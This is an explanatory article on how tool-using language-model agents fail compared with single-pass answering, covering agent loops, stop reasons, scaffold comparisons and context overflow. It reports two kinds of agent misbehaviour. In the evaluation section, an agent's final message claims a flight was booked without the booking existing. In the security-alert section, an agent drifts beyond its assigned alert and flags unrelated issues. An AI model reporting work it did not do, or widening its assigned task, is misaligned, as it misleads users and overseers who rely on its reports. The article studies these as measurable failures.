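# How Tool-Using Language-Model Agents Fail, Compared with Answering in One Pass

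## Answering in one pass and working in a loop

A large language model is a computer program that takes text as input and produces text as output, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Developers use these models in two broad ways. In direct inference, the model receives a task once and returns its answer in one pass, without tools or further exchange. In the second, the model works as an agent. Software around it, called a scaffold or harness, calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it requests (such as a web search or a change to a file) and feeds the results back, until the model produces a final answer or something stops the run. Agents can complete tasks that are impossible in a single pass because they can look things up and respond to what they find, but they are also subject to kinds of failure that don't occur in direct inference.

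One task that illustrates the difference is stating the real GDP growth of Brazil, Japan, Kenya and Turkey in 2025, each to one decimal place. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked language models with and without web search questions of this form, varying the four countries. They took the true values from the World Bank and accepted any figure within 0.1 percentage points. The four parts of each question do not depend on one another, and a person with a browser could answer them all in minutes.

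### A single call to a model

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, short pieces that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. The model takes the input tokens, called the prompt, and generates output tokens one at a time. The software then turns the output tokens back into text. Engineers call this process inference. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes inference as the innermost step of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

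Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, which input and output usually share. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the total for Claude models includes the standing instructions, all earlier messages, tool descriptions, the results of tool calls, and the new output, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer. The newer Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and the others have 200,000. In any given call, a model can use only the contents of this window and what it learned in training.

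A call can stop for several reasons, and a developer's program can usually find out which. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven. The model may reach a natural end, hit the developer's output limit, produce a stop string the developer chose, request a tool, decline to answer, or fill the context window. A series of tool calls on Anthropic's own servers may also pause when it reaches its limit, which is ten iterations by default. Errors are a separate category, in which the request itself fails and the program receives an error code instead of a response.

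Under direct inference, the growth-rate question is one short prompt and one call, so very little can go wrong mechanically. *Rethinking Scale* (Wang and Brorsson, 2026), which tested small models on financial tasks, describes a model without a scaffold as either producing an output or timing out. The list of stop reasons adds a few possibilities. An output limit can cut the answer off, the model can refuse, or a server error can end the request. If the grading software expects four numbers in a fixed layout, the model can also get the layout wrong. But there is no tool request to misread and no other agent to misunderstand, and the history cannot grow because there is no second turn.

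A model that answers in one pass has only its memory to draw on. If its training data ended before statisticians published the 2025 figures, no amount of reasoning will recover them, and the model will probably either guess or answer that it doesn't have them. Some models write long chains of reasoning before they answer and may well catch a slip in arithmetic that way. But they cannot detect that a remembered figure is out of date, because nothing from outside enters the calculation. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) calls this kind of reasoning a "static black box".

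### The loop

Yao and colleagues proposed letting the model alternate between reasoning and acting, a remedy that agent developers have copied widely. For questions about facts, they gave a model three actions on Wikipedia. The search action returned the first five sentences of a page, or five similar titles if no page had the requested name. The lookup action returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given string, and the finish action submitted the answer. Between actions, the model wrote what they called thoughts, such as a plan or a remark on what the last page lacked.

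Their notation shows how little machinery this takes. Write *o* for an observation, meaning text that arrives from outside, and *a* for an action. When the model is about to choose its third action, its input is

c₃ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, o₃)

where o₁ contains the question and o₂ and o₃ are the results of the first two actions. A thought has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation. It only lengthens the sequence, to (c₃, thought), and so influences the actions that follow.

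In pseudocode, a minimal scaffold looks like this:

```
run_agent(task, tools):
    history = instructions + tool descriptions + task
    turn = 0
    repeat:
        if turn = MAX_TURNS or time is up:    end as LIMIT
        if history does not fit the window:   end as OVERFLOW
        output = call_model(history)
        if output filled the window:          end as OVERFLOW
        step = parse(output)
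        if step is unreadable:                end as FORMAT VIOLATION
        if step is a final answer:            end as ANSWER
        result = run_tool(step)
        history = history + output + result
        turn = turn + 1
```

An unexpected error on any line crashes the run. Scaffolds in actual use often handle more problems than this one does. Many send an error message back to the model after an unreadable step and let it try again, and some, including Codex, shorten the history when it grows too long. But they use the same basic loop. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) describes agents as typically just models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

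A turn is one pass through the loop, consisting of a call to the model, the action specified in the model's output and the result of that action. But Bolin uses the word for everything from a user's message to the agent's reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls, so sources that report "turns" may be counting very different things. A trace is the full record of a run, from the first prompt to how the run ended. Some researchers call it a transcript or trajectory.

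A single agent can also work on the growth-rate question. Stojanovska and colleagues allowed theirs eight searches and twelve page openings for four countries. On the first turn, the model might request a search for Turkey's real GDP growth in 2025, and the scaffold has to be able to read that request. Wang and Brorsson required their agents to put each thought, action and final answer between matching tags, and to write tool requests in JSON, a strict text format for structured data. A missing bracket makes such a request useless, and so does an output limit that cuts it off partway. If the limit is the cause, Anthropic advises developers to repeat the call with a higher one.

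Even if the request is sound, the tool can fail. The website may block automated visitors with a "403 Forbidden" error, the page may contain no text that the software can extract, or the connection may time out. If the page does load, its text is added to the history, where a long statistical report takes up space that the model will need for three more countries. The model may then copy the wrong figure from the page, such as a forecast made in 2024 instead of the final figure, or nominal growth, which includes inflation, instead of real growth. It may also ignore the result and repeat the same search. Yao and colleagues observed agents that kept repeating their earlier thoughts and actions and could not break out of the cycle.

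The last hazard is that an agent can use up its allowance with one country still missing, or stop too early. Anthropic documents cases in which a Claude model stops with an empty response of two or three tokens just after receiving a tool result.

The channel that introduces these problems also lets the model recover from them. When a website refuses a visit, the refusal appears in the history, and the model can try another source on the next turn. A model that misremembers a figure can find the correct one on a page. Anthropic considers it crucial for an agent to get such "ground truth" from its environment at every step, which direct inference doesn't provide.

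### A team of agents

The scaffold can also offer the model another agent as a tool. The agent that divides up the task and hands out the parts is then the orchestrator, and each agent that carries out a part is a sub-agent. Very little new code is necessary, because a hand-off is simply a tool call that starts a fresh copy of the loop:

```
call_subagent(request):
    return the final answer of run_agent(request, [search, open page])
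```

The most important thing in those two lines is how little information passes between the orchestrator and each sub-agent. In the version that Stojanovska and colleagues built, each sub-agent starts with an empty history and receives only the request that the orchestrator wrote. The orchestrator, which cannot search the web itself, receives only the sub-agent's final answer, without the pages, searches or errors that came before it. This design deliberately keeps long web pages out of the orchestrator's history and keeps the search for Kenya from cluttering the search for Japan.

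Other designs draw the boundary elsewhere. In Wang and Brorsson's system, a supervisor chooses among three specialists, one for financial concepts, one for language tasks such as judging the tone of a news item, and one for quantitative predictions. The supervisor follows a fixed protocol in which it must first pick exactly one specialist and may not answer. Once a result comes back, it must assess that result and give the final answer.

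The obvious plan for the growth-rate task is to give each of four sub-agents one country. This adds new ways to fail, mostly in the exchanges between the orchestrator and the sub-agents. The orchestrator may answer from memory when it should have delegated. It may leave the word "real" out of its request, and the sub-agent can't detect the omission because it has no access to the original question. The sub-agent can also fail in every way that a single agent can. If a website blocks it and its reply doesn't mention this, the orchestrator may send the same request again and run into the same block. Even if the sub-agent returns a correct figure, the orchestrator may use one from memory instead.

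An error rate that hardly matters in one call can matter a great deal in a loop, because a loop makes more calls. If every turn contains one tool call and each country takes one search and one page, direct inference needs one model call, a single agent needs nine (eight for the tools and one for the answer), and the team needs seventeen (three for each of the four sub-agents and five for the orchestrator). If every call had a one per cent chance of producing something unreadable, and the scaffold allowed no second attempt, such failures would spoil about 1 per cent of the direct runs, 9 per cent of the single-agent runs and 16 per cent of the team's. The one per cent is an invented figure, and failures in real runs are neither independent nor always fatal.

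The content of the calls also changes. The prompt for a single call is mostly static, but *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) points out that an agent's scaffold repeatedly assembles new prompts from sources of uneven quality, and that in a team of agents, one agent's bad evidence becomes another's input.

### How a run can end

Whatever happens along the way, a run ends in one of a small number of ways.

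| Ending | What it looks like in the growth-rate task | Can it happen in direct inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answer | Four figures in the required form, right or wrong | Yes |
| Context overflow | Web pages fill the window before the agent has all four figures | Only if the task or the answer is extremely long |
| Unparseable output | A search request with broken JSON, or a final answer that the grader cannot read | Only in the answer itself |
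| Failed hand-off | A sub-agent returns nothing usable and the orchestrator cannot finish | No |
| Time or step limit | The allowance runs out at the third country | Time limit only |
| Crash | The model provider's server returns an error, or the scaffold's own code fails | Yes, though with only one call at risk |

In the first row, "valid" refers only to the answer's form. An agent that reports growth of 2.1 per cent for a country whose economy grew by 3.4 per cent has given a valid but wrong answer. Overflow, unparseable output, a failed hand-off and an expired limit are structural failures, meaning that the run yields no valid answer to mark. Wang and Brorsson measure how often systems avoid such failures with a completion rate, the number of valid responses divided by the number of tasks. A response does not count as valid if a runtime error, a timeout or malformed output spoiled it.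 A system can have a high completion rate and poor accuracy, or the reverse. Crashes also lower the completion rate, but they are better counted separately because a server or the software that runs the test may be at fault, rather than the agent.

When a task changes something in the world, the agent's final message can't establish whether the task succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose last message says it has booked a flight. What Anthropic calls the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Such a run can look formally complete without having booked anything.

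Whether a failure is a wrong answer or a structural failure also depends on the scaffold. When the same website turns three agents away, one may find the figure elsewhere and answer correctly, another may guess and answer wrongly, and a third may keep trying the page until its allowance is gone, which is a structural failure. Designers can also deliberately change which kind of failure occurs. Yao and colleagues limited their agents to seven steps on one set of questions and five on another. In one variant, when an agent reached the limit without an answer, the model answered from memory 21 times and the most common answer became the result. Under this rule, a run that would have ended without an answer produces one, and if that answer is incorrect, the run counts as a wrong answer instead of a structural failure.

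Careless code can have the same effect by accident. Anthropic's short sample loop for developers runs tools as long as the model requests them and treats any other response as final. It would therefore accept a refusal, or an answer that a token limit cut off after two countries, as a finished answer. For this reason, Anthropic tells developers to check the stop reason on every response. If a scaffold skips that check, it will record a cut-off answer as an ordinary wrong answer, and only the trace will show that the model never finished writing.

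## The same models tested with and without a scaffold

To find out how a scaffold changes a model's failures, researchers have to keep the model and tasks the same and change only the software around the model. Several teams published such comparisons in 2026, with very different results. One scaffold nearly doubled a model's average score. With another, a model that had solved 53 per cent of its tasks in one pass solved none.

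### Small models on financial tasks

*Rethinking Scale* tested the most models, 27 openly available ones with fewer than ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 50 samples from each of 20 financial datasets. The tasks include judging the sentiment of a news item, answering numerical questions about company reports, predicting share prices and summarising documents. Every run used a temperature of 0, which makes a model always pick its most probable next token, so chance had little influence on the answers.

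Each model ran in three set-ups. In direct inference, it received the prompt that came with the dataset. As a single agent, it could also use a calculator, Wikipedia and web search, with a cap of five turns. The third set-up was the team of a supervisor and three specialists described earlier. Both kinds of agent had the same tool definitions and format rules, so the difference between them comes from splitting up the work.

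| Set-up | Completion rate | Lost runs, out of 27,000 | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inference | 99.67% | about 90 | 0 |
| Single agent with tools | 79.92% | about 5,400 | 4.85 |
| Supervisor with three specialists | 72.01% | about 7,600 | 0.36 |

The third column is calculated from the completion rates, with 27,000 attempts per set-up (27 models × 20 datasets × 50 samples). About 90 runs were lost under direct inference, presumably to timeouts. The same models lost about sixty times as many runs on the same tasks when they worked as single agents, even though the agents' instructions included tags and JSON templates meant to prevent malformed tool calls, invented tools and endless loops.

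The causes of the failed agent runs are less clear. *Rethinking Scale* sorts the failures into categories in a figure but does not define the categories. One category, "No Delegation", appears even for the single agent, which has no other agent to delegate to. The failure totals are therefore more trustworthy than the breakdown by category.

The response-quality figures also need care. For each dataset, the measure compares the agent's score *s* with the score from direct inference:

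g = (s_agent − s_direct) / (|s_direct| + 0.00000001)

The sign flips for measures where lower is better, and the tiny constant prevents division by zero. *Rethinking Scale* averages *g* over the datasets within each of eight kinds of task, then averages the eight results with equal weight to get the overall figure. Direct inference scores 0 because it is the baseline.

The same improvement in score gives a larger relative gain when the starting score is lower. Raising a score from 0.60 to 0.90 is a gain of 0.5, but raising it from 0.01 to 0.31 is a gain of 30. Picking out names in financial text is a kind of task with only one dataset in this study, so a gain of 30 there would add 3.75 to the overall quality figure. The agent could then halve its scores on the other seven kinds of task and still finish with a quality of about 3.3, because scores can't fall below zero and so relative gains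 can't fall below −1.

Taken literally, the formula makes 4.85 an average gain of 485 per cent. No score in the study can exceed 1, so direct inference must have scored 0.17 or less in at least one case for the average gain to be that large. A few such cases may account for most of the average.

The prompts may explain some of those low scores. Direct inference used the datasets' own prompts without further engineering, while the agents' instructions were to work out the required answer format before reasoning. A small model that answers a yes-or-no question with a paragraph gets no credit under exact matching, and a better prompt could fix that without any tools. The formula also has no term for unfinished runs, and an average can change a great deal depending on whether those runs count as zero or are excluded.

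*Rethinking Scale* concludes that the single agent offers the best balance of performance and cost, and that the team adds overhead for little gain. The version published in July 2026 limits the conclusion about teams to small models and "routing-based" teams. This restriction makes sense because a supervisor that must pick exactly one specialist never combines the work of several, so the team does roughly what a single agent does, with extra calls before and after.

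### A coding model that had to find its own file

A low turn limit can decide the result of such a comparison. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) asked models to write missing methods (self-contained pieces of a program) for Django, a Python framework for building websites. They used 359 tasks and counted an answer as correct only if it passed all of Django's tests for that method. In the one-pass test, the model received a description of the method and the whole source file with the method removed. In the scaffold test, which used the coding agent SWE-agent, the model received the description and the file's location, and had to open the file itself.

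| Model | One pass | SWE-agent, 10 steps | SWE-agent, 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 52.92% | 0.0% | not run |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.85% | 24.51% | not run |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 64.07% | 8.59% | not run |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.57% | 39.62% | 63.51% |

The two SWE-agent-LM models are Qwen models trained further on records of agents fixing software. With ten steps, the larger one scored 27 percentage points below its one-pass score. With 75 steps, it recovered almost all of that loss, solving eleven fewer tasks than in one pass. Shibaev and colleagues infer that the short runs failed mainly because they ran out of steps. This is plausible, but it is based on the two scores rather than on a count of how runs ended. When an agent reached the limit, the scaffold submitted whatever the agent had written so far, so a run that needed more steps would look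 like an ordinary wrong answer.

The two ordinary Qwen models did far worse with the scaffold than without it. Shibaev and colleagues only had the budget to try 75 steps with one other model, so nobody knows how much of the loss these two would have recovered with that many steps.

SWE-agent-LM-7B was the only model that scored higher with the scaffold, mainly because its one-pass score was so low. After its extra training, it often wrapped its answers in tags that the grading software couldn't read. The grader could not run SWE-agent-LM-7B's answers on 113 tasks that the original Qwen model had solved. A scaffold can therefore appear to help because training has made the model's answers without it worse.

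A scaffold can add very little on this task. The file contains most of what the model needs, and with direct inference the model has it from the start, while the agent must use turns to fetch it. The ten-step limit was also twice the limit in the financial study, although few of the financial tasks should need that many turns.

### Sorting real security alerts from false ones

In the next comparison, agents had more to gain from exploring. Software companies scan their code with tools that flag possible vulnerabilities, and many of the alerts are false. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) asked three models to tell false alerts from real ones. Their plain prompt contained the scanner's warning, the full text of the flagged file and an outline of the project. They then ran the same models inside three scaffolds (Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent), turning off web browsing where they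 could.

The main test used the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of small Java programs, each known to be either vulnerable or harmless. Scanners had flagged 1,303 of its 1,325 harmless programs. The table shows the percentage of harmless programs still counted as vulnerable after each model checked the alerts, so lower is better.

| Model | Plain prompt | Aider | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
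| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 14.3 | 14.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 20.3 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11.2 | 13.2 | 15.8 | 13.1 |

SWE-agent cut Claude's false alarms by almost three quarters. Aider achieved about half that improvement in a single round with about a tenth as many tokens, so some of the benefit probably comes from a different prompt rather than from exploring the code. GPT-5 gained less, and DeepSeek Chat did best with no scaffold.

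One of the programs shows how a tool can help. Text from a visitor's cookie seems to reach a database query, which would be dangerous, but the query uses a fixed, harmless string whenever (7 × 18) + 106 is greater than 200. With the plain prompt, Claude called the program vulnerable. In SWE-agent, Claude dismissed the alert because the sum is 232, so the dangerous branch could never run. Xiong and Zhang examined 256 cases in which the agent corrected a mistake made with the plain prompt. In 51 per cent of them, the agent had read at least one file other than the flagged one.

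The agent's advantage seems to come from its step-by-step search, not simply from having extra information. Xiong and Zhang tested this on 50 alerts from five C and C++ projects, using code newer than Claude's training data. Claude recognised 8 of the 22 false alerts with the plain prompt and 21 in SWE-agent. When the researchers put exactly the files that the agent had opened into a single prompt, Claude still recognised only 8. An agent limited to one turn recognised 9. When the agent could take several turns but not open other files, its overall accuracy fell from 96 to 44 per cent, and it answered "unknown" on all 26 alerts that it no longer classified correctly. The test covered only 50 alerts and one model, but the gap is wide.

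*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) found a similar result in medicine. It altered facts in patients' records and scored whether models' answers changed as they should. Five of six models scored 2.5 to 20.3 percentage points higher when they fetched sections of the record through a tool than when they answered in a single pass. The sixth fetched the same sections but did not improve. The highest score with the tool was only about 27 per cent.

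When Xiong and Zhang gave Claude in SWE-agent the benchmark's truly vulnerable programs, it also dismissed 314 of 1,411 (22 per cent) as false alarms. The rate was about 1 per cent for attacks through database queries but 77 per cent for weak encryption, which Claude tended to treat as a question of good practice instead of a real danger. They ran this check only on their best combination, so it doesn't show whether the plain prompt would have missed fewer.

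DeepSeek's decline has a different explanation. In 145 cases, it correctly dismissed the alert with the plain prompt but called the program vulnerable in SWE-agent. Xiong and Zhang read the agent's reasoning in these cases and found what they call scope drift. The agent was asked to check one alert, but it looked for anything that might be wrong, such as an error message that reveals too much or a cookie without a recommended setting, and reported the program as vulnerable on those grounds. Having more turns gave it more chances to find such problems.

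### Counting repaired and broken answers

DeepSeek's average changed little, but many of its individual verdicts changed. If its false alarms rose only from 11.2 to 13.1 per cent even though it spoiled 145 correct verdicts, it must also have corrected about 120 wrong ones.

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, counted both in a study where scaffolds helped almost everywhere. They asked a "builder" model, usually a strong one, to write a scaffold for a weaker target model. The tasks were 3,900 questions about what characters in short scenarios know, believe or want. The builder could test its scaffold on a sample of 195 questions with answers, and typically did so about five times. The scaffolds sorted questions by type, gave the target model a tailored prompt for each type, forced its answers into the right format and, where possible, worked out the answer in ordinary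 code. They were not mainly loops with tools.

All 57 scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini improved on a plain prompt. The model's average score rose from 0.488 to 0.763 across all runs, and to 0.912 in the best run. The best scaffold corrected 1,717 wrong answers and made 105 right answers wrong. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger model that started at 0.761, the best scaffold corrected 772 answers and made 63 wrong. GPT-5.4-mini's score also rose by 0.17 to 0.22 when it wrote scaffolds for itself, so the gains did not depend entirely on a stronger model writing them.

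Scores on the builder's sample were on average only 0.02 higher than on the full set, so the scaffolds carried over to questions that the builder had not seen. But these questions came from the same four collections as the sample, and the plain prompt was not adapted to those collections in a comparable way. In the best run, code and fixed rules alone produced 86 per cent of the answers. For those questions, the comparison is between a language model and a program that another model wrote, rather than between one model with and without a scaffold. In another run, however, code settled fewer than half of the questions, and the score still reached 0.870.

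Five builders each wrote scaffolds for Gemini, giving 20 combinations of builder and question collection. Gemini's average score fell in 9 of them, mostly on collections where it was already doing well. GPT-5.4-mini's average score did not fall in any of the matching 20 combinations.

Some arithmetic explains why this happens. Let *A* be the share of questions a model gets right without the scaffold, *f* the share of its wrong answers that the scaffold fixes, and *b* the share of its right answers that the scaffold breaks. Then

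change in accuracy = f(1 − A) − bA

Qian and colleagues report that the strongest scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini fixed 83 per cent of wrong answers and broke 7 per cent of right ones. For a model that starts at 49 per cent accuracy, those rates give a gain of about 39 points. If the same rates applied to a model that starts at 98 per cent, as Gemini does on one of the collections, it would lose about 5 points, because nearly all its answers are already right. The break-even starting accuracy is *A* = *f*/(*f* + *b*), where *f* is the share of wrong answers fixed and *b* the share of right answers broken. Here it is about 92 per cent. Real rates will vary from model to model, but the same calculation works for DeepSeek. SWE-agent fixed about four fifths of DeepSeek's false alarms and broke about an eighth of its correct verdicts, which puts the break-even point near 86 per cent, below DeepSeek's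 starting accuracy of 89 per cent.

Some scaffolds break about as many answers as they fix. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two models, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, that answer questions about images and can write code to crop, enlarge or measure them. They ran each model normally and then with an instruction not to use code. On questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, only the tool-using run was right 9.3 per cent of the time, and only the tool-free run was right 9.4 per cent of the time. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5 and 4.0 per cent. In most of the remaining cases, both runs were right.

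Guo and colleagues also replaced the results of DeepEyesV2's tool calls with an empty placeholder. In 83 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of task, the model's answer stayed right or stayed wrong. The model therefore often called tools without needing their results. In the paper's opening example, an agent is asked what a glove is made of and writes code that only displays the original picture again.

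### What separates helpful scaffolds from harmful ones

A scaffold clearly helps when it supplies something the model cannot produce by itself. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) contains 200 multiple-choice geochemistry questions, most of which call for a numerical simulation. Without the simulator, models scored between 27 and 42 per cent, while always choosing the most common answer letter would score 31.5 per cent. Longer reasoning could not make up for the missing calculation. A scaffold similarly helps with the growth-rate question if the figures appeared after the model's training ended. By contrast, *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) found that when questions contained distracting material, agents with tools did not necessarily beat the same models reasoning without them. The paper concludes that a tool is worth the burden of its format and rules only if it adds a real capability.

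A model's size alone does not determine how much it benefits from a scaffold. In the study by Qian and colleagues, the weaker target gained more. But Claude gained far more from SWE-agent than DeepSeek did, and the small financial models lost a fifth of their runs when used as agents. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model in the test, Claude Opus 4.7, gained the most from scaffolds that imposed a plan, and its accuracy varied by up to 28 points between scaffolds. This contradicted Starace's prediction that more capable models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

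These results may differ because the scaffolds leave different decisions to the model. The kind of scaffold that Qian and colleagues tested makes most decisions in advance. It gives the target model a narrower question and a fixed form for its answer, and a weak model can do well under those conditions. SWE-agent lets the model choose which file to open, how to interpret it and when to stop. Those choices can lead the model to evidence that no single prompt contained, but they also give it many more opportunities to go wrong if it chooses badly. No single study tested this whole explanation, and the models and tasks differ between studies.

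Even a strong model can get questions wrong with tools that it answered correctly without them. *ReVision* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model at least forty times the size of those in the financial study, on 11,572 questions about images. Such errors occurred even though tools raised the model's accuracy on all six sets of questions. In one example, the model replaced a correct answer drawn from the image with a wrong one based on text it had retrieved.

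A developer therefore does better to decide whether to use a scaffold for each kind of task than to use one everywhere. Qian and colleagues recommend measuring how much room for improvement the plain model leaves on each part of a job, and using heavier scaffolding only where there is enough. A fairly small trial may be enough to decide this. In their 57 runs with GPT-5.4-mini, a scaffold's best score on the 195 sample questions closely predicted its score on the full set, with a correlation of 0.96.

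## Running out of context window

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to resend the whole history on every turn. Each turn makes that history longer, and eventually it may no longer fit in the context window. This failure, called context overflow, is easier to predict than most others because it depends mainly on how many tokens each turn adds.

### How a history grows

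Suppose the first call contains *P* tokens (the instructions, the tool descriptions and the task) and every turn adds *g* tokens of model output and tool results. On turn *t*, the model reads

P + g(t − 1)

tokens. If the window holds *W* tokens and the scaffold reserves *R* of them for the model's reply, turn *t* fits only while P + g(t − 1) + R ≤ W.

With a window of 200,000 tokens and a reserve of 16,000, the input can be at most 184,000 tokens. If the prompt is 10,000 tokens and each turn adds 4,000, the input is 182,000 tokens on turn 44, which fits. On turn 45 it would be 186,000, and the run overflows.

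The amount the model reads grows much faster than the history does, because it rereads the old material every time. Over *T* turns, the total is

TP + gT(T − 1)/2

which grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. By the end of turn 44, the model in the example has read about 4.2 million tokens, although its history never exceeded 182,000. A run twice as long would involve almost four times as much reading.

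Most providers reduce the cost by caching, which means they store the part of the prompt that the model has already processed and charge less to reuse it. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists the price of a million input tokens as $10 at the normal rate, $12.50 when the provider stores them and $1 when it reuses them. At those prices, the input for the 44 turns would cost about $42 without caching and about $6 with it. But caching doesn't prevent overflow, because cached tokens still take up space in the window, as Anthropic points out.

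Real histories don't grow this evenly. If one early tool result contains 120,000 tokens on top of the usual 4,000, the same run fails on turn 15 instead of turn 45. The run fails on the same turn whether the big result arrives on turn 1 or turn 13, though the model processes more tokens in total if it arrives early, because every later call includes it. From turn 14 onwards, a result of that size ends the run on the next call. An agent can therefore open a long report safely at the start of a task and then overflow the context window by opening an equally long one near the end.

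The squared term in the formula also explains part of the appeal of sub-agents. If four sub-agents divide the 44 turns equally, each starting with its own 10,000-token prompt, together they read about 1.3 million tokens instead of 4.2 million, and no single history exceeds 50,000 tokens. The orchestrator's own calls add to that total, and hand-offs introduce new kinds of failure.

### Current window sizes

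The largest context windows in common use now hold about a million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Even the small Claude Haiku 5.5 has a million-token window, up from 200,000 tokens in its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) lists the windows of eight proprietary models from 2026. Grok 4.6 has the smallest, at 500,000 tokens, and the other seven have between 922,000 and 1.05 million.

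The table below applies the example above to these windows. It reserves 16,000 tokens for output in every window except GPT-6 Astra's, for which it uses OpenAI's input limit.

| Model | Window | First turn that no longer fits | Tokens read before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Claude models | 200,000 | 45 | 4.2 million |
| Grok 4.6 | 500,000 | 120 | 29 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 230 | 107 million |
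| Newer Claude models | 1,000,000 | 245 | 121 million |

A window five times as large allows about five and a half times as many turns, but the model reads almost 29 times as many tokens in total before the window overflows. Most developers would notice the cost. OpenAI also doubles its input price for any prompt above 272,000 tokens, a threshold the example run crosses on turn 67. With the largest windows, many runs will therefore probably reach a budget limit well before they fill the window.

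Several things fill the context window faster than a developer might expect. Tool descriptions take up space even if the model never uses the tools, and the model's reasoning can build up over a conversation. For older Claude models, Anthropic's software drops the reasoning from a finished exchange once the user sends a new message. For newer models, it keeps the reasoning by default, so each new task in a long conversation starts with a longer history. Images also take up space, and an agent that works from many screenshots may reach Anthropic's limit on request size before the token limit.

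Most models also have no running count of the space they have left. Anthropic's software gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 this count after every tool call (for example, 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used). No other Claude model receives these updates, though developers can give some of them an explicit budget. Without either, a model about to open a long file can only guess whether it will fit.

### What happens at the limit

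When an agent's history outgrows the context window, the provider may reject the call, the model's output may stop partway, or software may delete old messages without notice so the call can go ahead. The outcome depends on the provider, the model's generation and the developer's settings, and it affects how the failure appears in the results.

Running out of context is easiest to identify when the provider rejects the request. If the input alone exceeds the window, Anthropic returns the error "prompt is too long" for every model, and OpenAI also returns an error by default. Some agent frameworks convert these errors into their own, such as Strands Agents' *ContextWindowOverflowError*, which covers the messages, standing instructions and tool definitions together. A developer's code can then recognise the problem and shorten the history. A scaffold that doesn't handle the error will crash,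 and someone reading only the final status may blame the provider's server or a bug.

The second outcome arises when the input fits but the reply doesn't. In turn 45 of the example, the input is 186,000 tokens, the window is 200,000 and the request allows up to 16,000 tokens of output. Claude 4.5 models and later ones accept this call and can write until the window is full, so the turn succeeds if the model needs only a few hundred tokens to request a search. Older Claude models reject the call in advance because the input and the requested output together exceed the window, unless the developer has opted in to the newer behaviour.

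On Haiku 4.5, therefore, the example run could continue past turn 45. By turn 48 the input would be 198,000 tokens, leaving 2,000 for the reply, and on turn 49 Anthropic would refuse the call. If the reply on turn 48 needed more than 2,000 tokens, it would be cut off, perhaps partway through a tool request. A scaffold that doesn't check the stop reason would log the broken JSON as a format violation, although the real cause was a lack of space.

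The size of the reserve matters most when the answer is long. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to fill in large tables from the web. One task calls for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours between January 2010 and May 2025, with the date, name, country, city and venue of each. The correct table has 533 rows, or 2,665 cells. Assuming eight tokens per cell, it would need about 21,000 tokens, more than the 16,000 reserved in the example. A larger reserve would fit the table but leave the agent fewer turns to find the concerts.

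Silent deletion is harder to detect because the run continues. OpenAI offers a setting called "auto" that drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. Chat products such as claude.ai can also discard the oldest messages first. In an agent run, the oldest message is often the task. An agent working on the growth-rate question might lose the instruction to report real growth, or the names of two of the four countries, and then answer a different question. The run would count as a wrong answer, and its final status would not show that the context had overflowed.

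Deletion may also start earlier than a developer expects. *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that the "auto" setting cut any input above about 75,000 tokens down to about 72,000, far below the models' limits. This is one user's account, and the cause may have been a fault that OpenAI has since fixed. A developer can easily check for it by comparing the number of tokens sent with the number the provider reports as processed.

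Many scaffolds now avoid all three outcomes by summarising old turns before the window fills, a technique called compaction. The summaries lose some information, and models often become less accurate well before they reach the limit.

### What fills the window in practice

A single careless command can fill an agent's context window. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai et al., 2025) includes the trace of an agent working on a Linux computer. The agent had to write several items to a log file, including the contents of two directories, and then set the file's owner and permissions. To list the top-level directory, it ran `find /`, which lists every file on the machine. The output, more than four million characters long, also went into the agent's history.

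At roughly four characters per token, that is about a million tokens, which would not fit even in GPT-6 Astra's context window. The agent had put all its commands into one script, which had run to the end, so it only had to declare the task finished. But the overflow made the next call impossible. A depth limit on the command would have prevented this, as Zheng and colleagues suggest. So would a scaffold that cuts off any tool result above a certain length, which is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model setting a limit itself.

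An agent's own writing can also gradually fill the context window. Wong and colleagues found that some of their agents ran out of space because they wrote overly long intermediate steps or got stuck in unproductive loops, which can also use up a time or step limit. They don't report how often this happened, but their figures on tool use make the explanation plausible. The single agents averaged only between one and six web pages per task, and the tool that opened them returned a summary rather than the full page, so web pages alone probably didn't fill the window very often. By comparison, people solving a sample of the tasks consulted 44 pages on average. Reading that many in full, at 4,000 tokens each, would take 176,000 tokens, enough to overflow the window in the example.

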